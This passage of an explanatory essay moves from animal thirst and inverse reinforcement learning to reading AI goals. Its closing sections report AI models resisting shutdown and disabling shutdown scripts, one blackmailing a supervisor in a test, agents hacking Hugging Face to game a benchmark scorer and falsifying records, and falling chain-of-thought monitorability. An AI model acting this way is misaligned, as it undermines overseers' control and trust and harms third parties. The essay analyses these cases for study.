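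Lopez and colleagues conclude that thirst has very little direct control over goal-directed actions. The everyday explanation that someone presses the button on a water fountain because they are thirsty may still be true, but it leaves out that the person had learned what water is worth when thirsty. *Preference vs Aversion* treats bodily states such as thirst and learned preferences as two kinds of motivation that can conflict, and examines how they match as often as they do. Part of the answer must be that animals drink so often. A deer that has drunk from streams all its life, sometimes thirsty and sometimes not, has had many chances to learn what water is worth in each state.

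Other research seems to show that a bodily need can direct an animal without any such learning. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* contrasts Dickinson and Balleine's results with an experiment by Robinson and Berridge, in which rats short of salt sought it although they had never tasted it in that state. Dickinson and Balleine's review, *Motivational control of goal directed action*, offers a way to reconcile the findings. A signal that an animal associates with an outcome can attract the animal as soon as the outcome meets a need, but the value that guides a goal-directed action has to come from experience.

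This makes it harder to say what "the desire in thirst" refers to. It could be the bodily state caused by going without water, which makes an animal restless and draws it towards signs of water, or it could be the learned desire for a certain drink, which guides the lever-pressing. Evidence about the content of one isn't automatically evidence about the other. For example, switching on a mouse's thirst neurons with light produces the bodily state, while the devaluation test is about the learned desire.

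### What the test can distinguish

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, also stresses that we need to know an animal's beliefs to infer its desires from its behaviour, and its desires to infer its beliefs. Devaluation experiments partly avoid this circle because the experimenters control what the rat could have learned. The experimenters also compare many rats with different histories. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), Bennett argues that we can't interpret single episodes and have to study how an animal responds to whole classes of situations.

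A rat that stops pulling the chain but keeps pressing the lever must distinguish between the two drinks, so it isn't working just for liquid of any kind. But what the lever produces can be described as "the lemon-flavoured solution", "the sour drink", "a mouthful of carbohydrate" or "what comes out of the thin tube". If the drink makes the rat ill, it loses its value under all these descriptions at once. An experimenter could separate some of them, for instance by offering lemon without maltodextrin, but each new drink would also have several descriptions.

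The five candidates for thirst raise the same difficulty. When Lopez and colleagues gave their rats unlimited water, they changed the value of swallowing the solution, being filled by it and enjoying it all at once. To test whether a rat wants to swallow or to be filled, an experimenter would have to train it to press a lever for a drink that drains out before reaching the stomach, and to pull a chain for water through a stomach tube. The experimenter would then have to devalue one outcome but not the other, and let the rat experience the change in value.

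### Animals without words

Some philosophers think it is hopeless to look for the exact content of a desire in an animal that can't speak. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* describes a "language-test argument" by which Descartes denied that animals think. Two modern arguments, from Donald Davidson and Stephen Stich, are more directly about content.

Davidson considered a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak tree. We say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, but nothing seems to settle whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. The dog also doesn't seem to have the many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water, that would make one of its thoughts a thought about a *tree*. Stich argued similarly that a dog knows so little of what we know about bones that our word "bone" doesn't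 quite express what it believes. If the argument is sound, it extends to desires, and "the deer wants water" is at best a rough translation of what the deer wants.

Davidson also argued that animals have no beliefs. He thought a creature must have the concept of belief to have beliefs, and that having this concept requires interpreting what others say. Since desires explain actions only together with beliefs, animals would then have no desires either.

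Stich's argument is the more worrying for anyone who wants to know what thirst is for, but it establishes less than it seems to, because a desire can have a satisfaction condition without containing anything that corresponds to our words. Shea and colleagues give the example of a restaurant where customers order by number. When a waiter writes "142", the chef makes Sichuan beef with rice. No part of "142" stands for beef or for rice, but it is clear whether the chef has carried out the order. We can likewise use the word "water" to say what would satisfy a deer without supposing that the deer has our concept of water.

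The comparison is imperfect because "142" means beef with rice only by people's agreement on a menu, and deer have no such agreement. Shea and colleagues accept that what makes something a representation is controversial. But this is the general problem of what gives any desire its content, and it would remain if the deer could talk. Speech doesn't guarantee exactness either, as Millie's "I want to drink some milk" shows.

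Andrews and Radenovic, in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, offer a limited defence of the view that human mental abilities evolved gradually from those of other animals, and that we should therefore expect to find their precursors in other species. This view makes it reasonable to look for something like desire in a rat, but we can't infer from it how definite the rat's desires are, since a precursor might be much vaguer than what evolved from it.

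A creature seems able to make a mistake without having the concept of one, contrary to Davidson's further argument. A sated rat presses a lever for a drink as though the drink were still worth having, tastes it, and then presses less. We can explain this correction without assuming that the rat thinks "I was wrong".

### Preferences without desires

Readers who still doubt that rats have desires might accept that they have *preferences*, a more modest kind of state that Spurrett (2018) describes in *The Descent of Preferences*. Most philosophers, he says, take desires to be states of a whole person, often conscious, which combine with beliefs to give reasons for action. He uses "preference" for an internal state that represents how valuable an outcome or an action is likely to be. Preferences needn't be conscious or play any part in reasoning, and he thinks that some insects plausibly have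 them. They differ from the revealed preferences of economics, which needn't correspond to anything inside the agent.

Spurrett argues that evolution should often favour such states because they help an animal use its body efficiently. Most actions have several benefits and drawbacks. A trip to a watering hole provides water but takes energy and time, and may expose the animal to a predator. The animal's needs also keep changing, and its internal signals can be hard to interpret. The response of its salt receptors depends partly on how much sodium is already in its body. An animal that can estimate the value of each option can compare drinking with resting or running away, whereas one with a fixed response to each signal will often do the wrong thing.

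The argument holds only under some conditions, because keeping track of values takes resources. Spurrett expects real animals to have preferences that are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent. For example, an animal might have detailed preferences about what to eat but use a cruder method to switch between feeding and other activities.

On this account, a rat that fails the devaluation test could still have preferences. Spurrett allows that preferences can attach to actions as well as outcomes, and Shea and colleagues describe the habit system as choosing by the stored values of actions. The sated rats that kept pressing had an outdated preference, since the drink was now worth less to them. We can say this without deciding whether they wanted to swallow the drink, be filled by it or enjoy it. Such a preference explains why an animal drinks instead of resting, but the animal could value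 drinking just as much whichever of these it wanted.

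## Inferring a reward function from choices

If we could write an animal's preferences as numbers, we might be able to infer those numbers from its choices. Computer scientists call this problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer picks a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each step an agent takes, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse problem, we watch the agent and try to infer the reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one early motive for this work was to model how humans and animals learn.

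At each step the agent is in some *state*, such as having a dry mouth, and chooses an *action*, which takes it to another state or leaves it where it is. Its *policy* is the rule for what it does in each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after a delay of one step and 0.81 after two. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards. The *value* of a state is the discounted total the agent can expect from there on.

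A state with no reward of its own can still have value if it leads to a reward later. This difference between value and reward is close to the difference between instrumental and intrinsic desire, so asking whether we can recover the reward is a mathematical version of asking where a chain of means and ends stops.

### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. (This is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, not Bertrand.) Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for an agent whose rewards depend only on which state it arrives in. The policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action *a*,

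(*P*π − *P*a)(*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

Here *R* lists the rewards, *I* is the identity matrix, and *P*π and *P*a give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action *a*. The expression (*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* gives the value of each state for an agent that follows the policy. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, no action leads to more valuable next states on average than the policy's action does.

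A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because an agent that wants nothing can do anything without missing out. No further experiment can rule out the zero reward. But it's a poor explanation of why a deer walks to the stream whenever it is thirsty, since a zero reward would fit just as well if the deer walked away.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from the reward functions that fit the observed policy, one under which that policy scores much higher than the alternatives. This rules out the zero reward, but it may still pick the wrong reward function, because a deer might only slightly prefer drinking to its next best option.

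### Paying for the means

A harder ambiguity comes from *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds bonuses to guide a learner towards its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that never changes which policies are optimal. Give each state any number you like, called its *potential*, Φ, except that a state which ends the episode must have a potential of 0. Then add this to the reward for each step:

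γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Suppose an agent begins in the state "dry", where it can wait or take a sip. A sip takes it to "mouth wet", and from there it can only swallow, which takes it to "hydrated" and ends the episode. Reward A gives 1 for reaching "hydrated" and 0 otherwise, while reward B gives 0.9 for reaching "mouth wet" and 0 otherwise. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 1 at "mouth wet" and 0 elsewhere.

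| Step | Reward A | Bonus | A plus bonus | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (dry to dry) | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sip (dry to mouth wet) | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Swallow (mouth wet to hydrated) | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the bonus to reward A gives reward B. An agent with either reward sips straight away, because that is worth 0.9 and waiting a step first is worth only 0.81, and then it swallows. Agent A wants to be hydrated and sips as a means to that, while agent B wants a wet mouth and swallows because there is nothing else to do. Since they behave the same way, we couldn't tell them apart however long we watched them drink.

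The trick works in general because the agent gains a state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving. Over a whole sequence of steps, these gains and losses cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is safe without further assumptions about the environment.

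Watching the agents learn might not help either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives the bonuses with one that doesn't but starts with different estimates of what its actions are worth. With suitable starting estimates, and for many ways of choosing actions, the two behave identically throughout learning. Belief and desire trade off here too, since extra reward for one learner has the same effect on behaviour as higher initial expectations in the other.

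### An agent that can spit

Now let the agent spit, which takes it from "mouth wet" back to "dry" for no reward.

When its mouth is wet, Agent A swallows because that gives it a reward of 1 immediately. If it spat, it would have to sip again before it could swallow, so the same reward would come two steps later and be worth 0.81.

Agent B gets nothing for swallowing. Starting from "dry", it can sip and swallow for a total of 0.9. Or it can sip, spit and start again for ever, collecting 0.9 at every second step:

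0.9 + 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.81² + … = 0.9 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 4.74

So B never swallows, and the new option tells the two agents apart. (A real animal that sham drinks is harder to read, because it must first learn that the water no longer reaches its stomach.)

This doesn't contradict the theorem about potentials, because B is no longer A plus a bonus. The bonus for spitting would be 0.9 × 0 − 1, or −1, but B gives 0. B's reward for spitting made no difference while nobody could spit.

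We can construct an agent C that receives B's rewards and also loses 1 whenever it spits. Sipping and spitting then earns it 0.9 − 0.9 × 1, which is 0, so it swallows, as A does. Suppose we next add a stomach tube that takes the agent directly from "dry" to "hydrated". To keep behaving like A, C must get 1 for being hydrated through the tube, but still nothing for being hydrated by swallowing. As long as γ stays the same, we can always patch C in this way. But each patch makes C more contrived, and it begins to look like an awkward way of writing down A. Lewis's presumption in favour of natural contents would count against C.

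### Choosing new environments

Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments, as we did by adding the option to spit. They assume the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in. This assumption excludes C, which subtracts 1 for arriving in "dry" by spitting but nothing for staying there.

They show that, under that assumption, two rewards make the same policies optimal in every environment only if we can turn one into the other by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. They call this *representational* unidentifiability and compare it to measuring in cents instead of dollars. They also count the reward of zero everywhere as representational, since no number of experiments can rule it out. Any other ambiguity is *experimental*, and the right experiments can remove it.

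Adding a constant is harmless only if the agent can't affect how long the episode lasts. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, states this condition explicitly. If we add 1 to the reward for every step up to and including the one that reaches "hydrated", agent A can get 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 by sipping and swallowing, or 10 by waiting for ever, so it will wait.

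Amin and Singh first imagine an experimenter who can connect the states in any way at all. The procedure has two stages:

1. Offer the agent choices between staying in one state and moving to another, and keep the winners, as in a knockout tournament. This finds the best state, and a similar tournament finds the worst.
2. For each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent.

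Suppose "hydrated" is the best state and "dry" the worst, and we score them 1 and 0. If the agent is indifferent between keeping a wet mouth and a gamble with a 30% chance of being hydrated and a 70% chance of being dry, the wet mouth scores 0.3. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

Nobody has that much control over a deer, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only move the walls of a maze. In one maze, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square *x*, which passes through a square *y*. We can't tell whether it also likes *y*. If we move the walls so that *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four, and the agent goes to *y*, we learn that it likes *y* and roughly how much. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares, where the best square had a reward of 10, inferring the rewards from a single maze left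 an error of more than 5, even with the best choice of maze and settings.

The method assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every new maze. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) calls assumptions like this strong and doubts that they hold for agents built on language models. The assumption doesn't hold for deer, because a deer has to explore a new maze. While it explores, its route reflects what it has found out as much as what it wants.

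### Changing the discount rate

An agent that always takes the best action reveals which action is best, but not by how much. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that also get a bonus for acting unpredictably. These agents take every action some of the time but choose better ones more often, so the frequencies show how much better one action is than another.

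Even so, the reward isn't settled. If π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and λ is the weight it gives to unpredictability, then the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × (the average of *v* over the next state)

where *v* can be any function of the state. Whichever *v* we pick turns out to be the value function of an agent with that reward. Cao and colleagues explain this by counting. With *n* states and *k* actions there are *nk* rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers. That leaves *n* unknowns, one for each state.

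Later work has extended this limit without removing it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the limit holds however rich the data are, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for much more general sets of states and actions. Some researchers add a condition that selects one of the rewards that fit, as in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025). This gives the calculation a single answer, but the analyst chooses the condition, so we can't use it to determine whether a deer wants a wet mouth or water in its body.

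Cao and colleagues show that the policies of two agents with the same reward can together determine that reward up to an added constant, if the agents have different discount factors or live in sufficiently different environments.

For example, suppose agents A and B can't spit, and λ is 0.1. When γ is 0.9, both sip on about 61% of the occasions when they could. They often wait because waiting gives them further chances to be unpredictable. When γ is 0.5, A sips about 92% of the time and B about 99%. B sips more often because its reward arrives with the sip, while A's comes a step later, and a lower γ discounts later rewards more heavily.

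This separates A from B but doesn't single out A. A third agent that gets 0.05 for each wait, loses 0.4 for sipping and gets 2 for swallowing would match A's behaviour at both discount factors. The theorem requires the agents' actions to have more varied effects than they have in a world of three states. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for two agents and for three.

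It's hard to see how to use the result on deer, because we can't set a deer's discount factor. We might compare patient deer with impatient ones, but the theorem assumes that they all want the same thing, which is part of what we are trying to find out.

### When the ambiguity matters

For some purposes it makes no difference whether the agent has reward A or reward B. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask, for any method of learning a reward, which rewards would produce the same data and which would give the same answer for the purpose at hand. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the right answer.

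Someone who wants to build a robot that drinks as the agent does, with no option to spit, can use either A or B. Most kinds of data are good enough for such a purpose. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) likewise looks for a reward that approximately preserves how the players in a game respond to each other, rather than a player's exact reward. But the ambiguity matters to someone who asks what the agent's thirst is *for*, because they want to know whether it is A or B.

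Predicting what the agent will do in a new environment is also difficult. Suppose an action produces water half the time and nothing otherwise, and the episode then ends. The action is worth 0.5 on average whether the reward is 1 for water and 0 for nothing or the reverse, so no choice in this environment depends on which reward the agent has. If the chance of water then rises to 90%, the action is worth 0.9 under the first reward and 0.1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the odds have changed, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can imply any average reward. The proof requires rewards to depend on which state comes next, as they do in the thirst example.

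Comparisons between fragments of behaviour are more informative. A single comparison of a sip by itself with a swallow by itself would distinguish A from B, because A rewards only the swallow and B only the sip. Slightly unreliable comparisons can be even more informative than perfect ones. If people make more mistakes when two fragments are close in value, and we know exactly how the error rate depends on the gap, we can work out the gap from the error rate. But we can't get such comparisons from a deer at a stream, because it can't choose a sip without what normally follows it.

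### Agents that may be irrational

The option to spit let us tell A from B only because we assumed that both agents plan perfectly. An agent that sips and spits all day may be a good planner that wants a wet mouth, or a very bad planner that wants to be hydrated.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. We observe only the policy, and for any reward function, some planner would turn it into that policy.

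A perfect maximiser of *R* and a perfect minimiser of −*R* do exactly the same things. The maximiser of A sips and swallows because being hydrated gives a reward of 1. The minimiser of −A also sips and swallows, because being hydrated adds −1 to a total it is trying to make as low as possible. They would act alike in every environment, so tests with spitting, stomach tubes or new mazes can't tell them apart.

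Whether the second agent wants to avoid being hydrated depends on what wanting is, and we didn't learn that from watching the agent. If we want what we are disposed to bring about, then the agent doesn't want to avoid being hydrated, since it gets hydrated whenever it can, and the two descriptions are of one agent with one desire. But this theory doesn't help with the agent that spits all day, because a creature can want to be hydrated and still plan badly.

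### Why simplicity isn't enough

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both, and argue that this measure favours the wrong pairs. Three absurd pairs are always available:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero;
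- a planner that takes the biggest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the smallest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Any program that produces a planner and a reward can also produce the policy, with a little extra code to run the planner on the reward. A little more code turns the policy into any of the absurd pairs, so none of them can be much more complicated than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing a sensible pair takes only two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite either.

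Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the true pair is more complicated than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human irrationality is intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of a person would have to include many such details. If they are wrong, the true pair might be the simplest, though perhaps not by much. The conjecture is less secure for deer than for people, since a deer's planner could be quite simple, but the argument about minus signs applies equally to both.

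The mistake can badly mislead someone who wants to help. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that if we know nothing about the reward, then whatever we do, there is some reward for which our shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest shortfall anyone could have.

### Assumptions that make inference possible

The usual remedy is to assume that the agent is roughly rational and makes random mistakes, more often when little is at stake. This works well if the mistakes are random, but a deer may keep returning out of habit to a pool that has dried up. If we assumed its mistakes were random, we would conclude that it likes dry pools, and each further visit would make us more confident.

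We can do better by modelling particular weaknesses, such as impatience or forgetfulness, and estimating them along with the reward. Or we can study how the agent plans when we are confident about what it wants, and assume that it plans the same way elsewhere. If a hungry rat reliably takes the shortest route to food, we have some reason to expect it to be competent when it is thirsty. But at some point we have to assume a desire rather than infer it from the behaviour.

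Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points *normative assumptions*, because they include judgements about what counts as acting reasonably. They conclude that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. Lewis's principles for interpreting Karl serve much the same purpose. The evolutionary argument for Dennett's intentional stance is a good reason to reject the account of a deer as a minimiser of −A, but it is a worse guide to the details of what the deer wants, because what animals want isn't simply what evolution favoured.

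We also have to decide what to include in a state description. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that if we leave something out, the inferred reward can reflect the agent's beliefs as well as its desires. Suppose an agent wrongly thinks that the water it spits out still reaches its stomach. If our states record only whether its mouth is wet, we will infer that it enjoys spitting, much as the observer of the two glasses can attribute a desire in place of a belief.

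Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what we can predict about an agent when we don't know its beliefs. They assume that an internal model of the world guides the agent, and derive bounds on how it will behave in environments where nobody has observed it. An observer of the thirsty agent might be able to rule out some reactions to a new option, even without knowing whether the agent wants a wet mouth or water in its body.

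## Reading the goals of AI systems from what they do

The designers of an artificial agent choose its reward function, so they know exactly what they rewarded. They may still not know what the agent will pursue, because training can reward several things at once, just as a deer drinking at a stream swallows, fills its stomach and relieves its thirst together.

### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The character starts at the left of the level, and the coin is normally at the far right, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels like this until it played them well, then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

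A follow-up named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), writes the two possible goals as reward functions. One gives 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and the other gives 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end. On the training levels, both give 1 at the same time, so training the agent to get the coin also trained it to reach the end. Agents with either goal would have looked the same there, like agents A and B before either could spit.

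Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something its designers didn't intend. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a failure of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. Similarly, we learn little about what a deer wanted if it collapses on the way to the stream, but more if it walks past the water.

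How often an agent gets the coin can be a misleading measure of whether it is pursuing the coin. The agent in *CoinRun* trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and it still got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had been moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, presumably because it often ran into the coin on its way. The trained agent's small lead could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. It didn't seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

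Moving the coin rules out the coin as the agent's goal but leaves at least three other explanations. The agent may have been trying to reach the end of the level, which is the usual description. It may have been heading for the wall, which was also there in training. Or it may just run right, as a rat may press a lever out of habit, without representing any result.

More varied training helps. The more often Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random during training, the less likely their agents were to run past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and this small separation between the coin and the wall was enough to produce an agent that went for coins anywhere. But designers have to know which goals to separate. That is easy when the candidates are a coin and a wall, and much harder when the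 agent is a language model that can write, plan and use a computer.

### Models that avoid being shut down

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, reported that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) summarises the fullest version of Palisade's tests. Thirteen leading models had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a message that the next use of the command would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 88% to 95% of runs.

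A model that resists being shut down might want to keep running for its own sake, or it might only want to finish its maths problems, which it can't do once it is off. When Palisade told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% of runs in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if the shutdown interrupted their task left Grok 4 resisting in 67% of runs. When Palisade also said that this instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs.

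Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, by contrast, reports that stricter instructions raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. Palisade also varied whether the instruction came from the user or from the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), which may explain the difference. Its researchers considered both survival behaviour and unclear instructions, but thought these "can't be the whole explanation".

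Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, tried to separate the candidates. They work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, and built a similar test for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect a series of maths problems and then submit all its answers together. When it asked for the third problem, a message warned that its next request would shut it down, which would stop it from submitting anything. They ran each version 1,000 times:

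| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Only that the next request would shut it down | 7% |
| Also, in advance, that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| That allowing the shutdown came before everything else, and that it should keep making requests | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it had been wiped | 100% |
| To shut down after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

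The 7% is less dramatic than it seems, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would trigger shutdown. In many of the other runs, the model submitted the answers early or tried to save them, though in some runs of the second version it tried to disable the shutdown script. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful sabotage.

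The last version is the most useful here. Once the model has submitted its answers, shutting down no longer keeps it from completing the task, but it would still lose whatever it got from running. If the model had resisted in the earlier versions because it wanted to keep running, it should have resisted here too. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in this version, and in both versions with the clarified instructions, over 500 runs each.

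The model's beliefs also affected the results. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply with the original instructions, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. There were fewer failures after an advance warning, but it wrote this in 89% of them. A reply in the discussion below the post compares the test to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. Most players would assume the voice was part of the game, so taking the key wouldn't show that they feared the game's end.

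Another participant objects that the new instructions may have outweighed the model's reason to resist without removing it. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a capable model may work out that reason again each time it gets a task. Safety researchers call such aims *instrumentally convergent*. The objection is compatible with the experiment, which was about whether models want to keep running for its own sake. An instrumental desire to keep running can be dangerous too, since it could lead a model to disable its off switch just to finish some sums.

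The experiment also doesn't exclude a weak intrinsic desire to keep running. In every version that produced full compliance, the model had an instruction to shut down, which could have overridden such a desire. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the model might have a mild preference. A better test would let the model choose between stopping and continuing, with no task and no instruction either way.

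The behaviour in other experiments is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. In a test by Anthropic, Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic reported that most of the models it tested still used blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement had the same priorities. It couldn't tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up.

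Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes two more recent results. A Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, whose prompts didn't stress it either, found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of *another* model in 99.7% of trials when the two had previously worked well together. A desire to keep itself running can't explain this, but loyalty might, or imitation of the loyal characters in the stories it learned from.

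Thorstad adds that the Palisade study used a single task, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model, Grok 4. For now, the shutdown tests support the claim that models will sometimes resist shutdown to finish a task, but they are weak evidence that any of these models wants to survive for its own sake.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

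In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, OpenAI first said that the agents were fixated on finding a solution and had gone to get the answers.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different view in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which they carried out for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. During six days at OpenAI, they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that some 1,200 agents had sent one another. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer (the program that marks the test) and that stealing answers was a lesser motive.

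The most persuasive evidence is that the agents no longer needed the answers. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check *how* they had got the answers, so they didn't submit them. They still needed a way past the check they expected. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, there was no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

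This is the trade-off between belief and desire again. Someone who saw only that the agents had the right answers and didn't submit them might conclude that the agents didn't care about passing. The transcripts show that they cared a great deal but had a false belief about what passing required.

The agents' earlier behaviour supports the same reading. Many were already confident, correctly, that their tasks could not be completed in the intended way, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. Wijk and colleagues estimate that in the day or so before the attack, most of the agents' joint work went into making an improper answer look proper to the scorer, and the attack grew out of that work.

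The agents' stated reasons are less clear-cut. An AI classifier labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared resources or access | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
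| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the classifier had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Even this division is blurred, because a record of someone else's attempt might contain the answer but might also show how the scorer had treated that attempt. "They mainly wanted to understand the scorer" seems right as a description of the agents' shared project, but many individual agents may have had only a vague hope of finding something useful.

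Some agents also risked their own tasks to get information for the others. One that still had a large budget was asked to end its run early for an experiment, and reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed it had already spoiled its chances by seeing the answer, so it had little to lose by agreeing. Without that belief, an agent with a strong desire to keep running, or to pass its own test, should have refused. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain their helpfulness.

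One reason for caution about these findings is that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI and had no time to check the motive labels in detail. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, though the cases the investigators found were small tests. These problems affect the percentages more than the argument that the agents already had the answers, because that argument doesn't depend on a classifier's judgement about motives.

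### What models write about their reasons

Much of this evidence comes from a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes as it works through a problem. This text helps in inferring desires because it can reveal what the model believes, whereas experimenters can only indirectly arrange what a rat believes. But the text may not include everything that influences the model.

The chain of thought may also become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledged a substantial decrease in the "monitorability" of the model's chain of thought compared with GPT-5.6, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI measured it both in ordinary conditions and in conditions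 that encouraged the model to evade monitoring.

Lower monitorability means that a reader can learn less from what Astra writes, but it doesn't show that Astra has hidden goals. If the agents in July had written less about their beliefs, the investigators might have found that the agents had the answers but not why they withheld them. The measure is also about catching misbehaviour, which is easier than explaining it. A transcript could make it obvious that a model had cheated without showing whether it wanted a pass, the approval of other agents or something else.

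We could also ask a model what it wants. When Millie says she wants milk, her words are good evidence, though not exact. But a language model first learns to write from text by people, who often say they want to go on living, and further training can affect how it talks about itself. Training could lead a model to write "I don't want to be shut down" or "I have no desires", whatever it is disposed to do. A self-report is better evidence if it predicts something else, for instance if a model says it prefers one kind of task and later picks that task when the options are described in unfamiliar terms.

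### Choices and inner states

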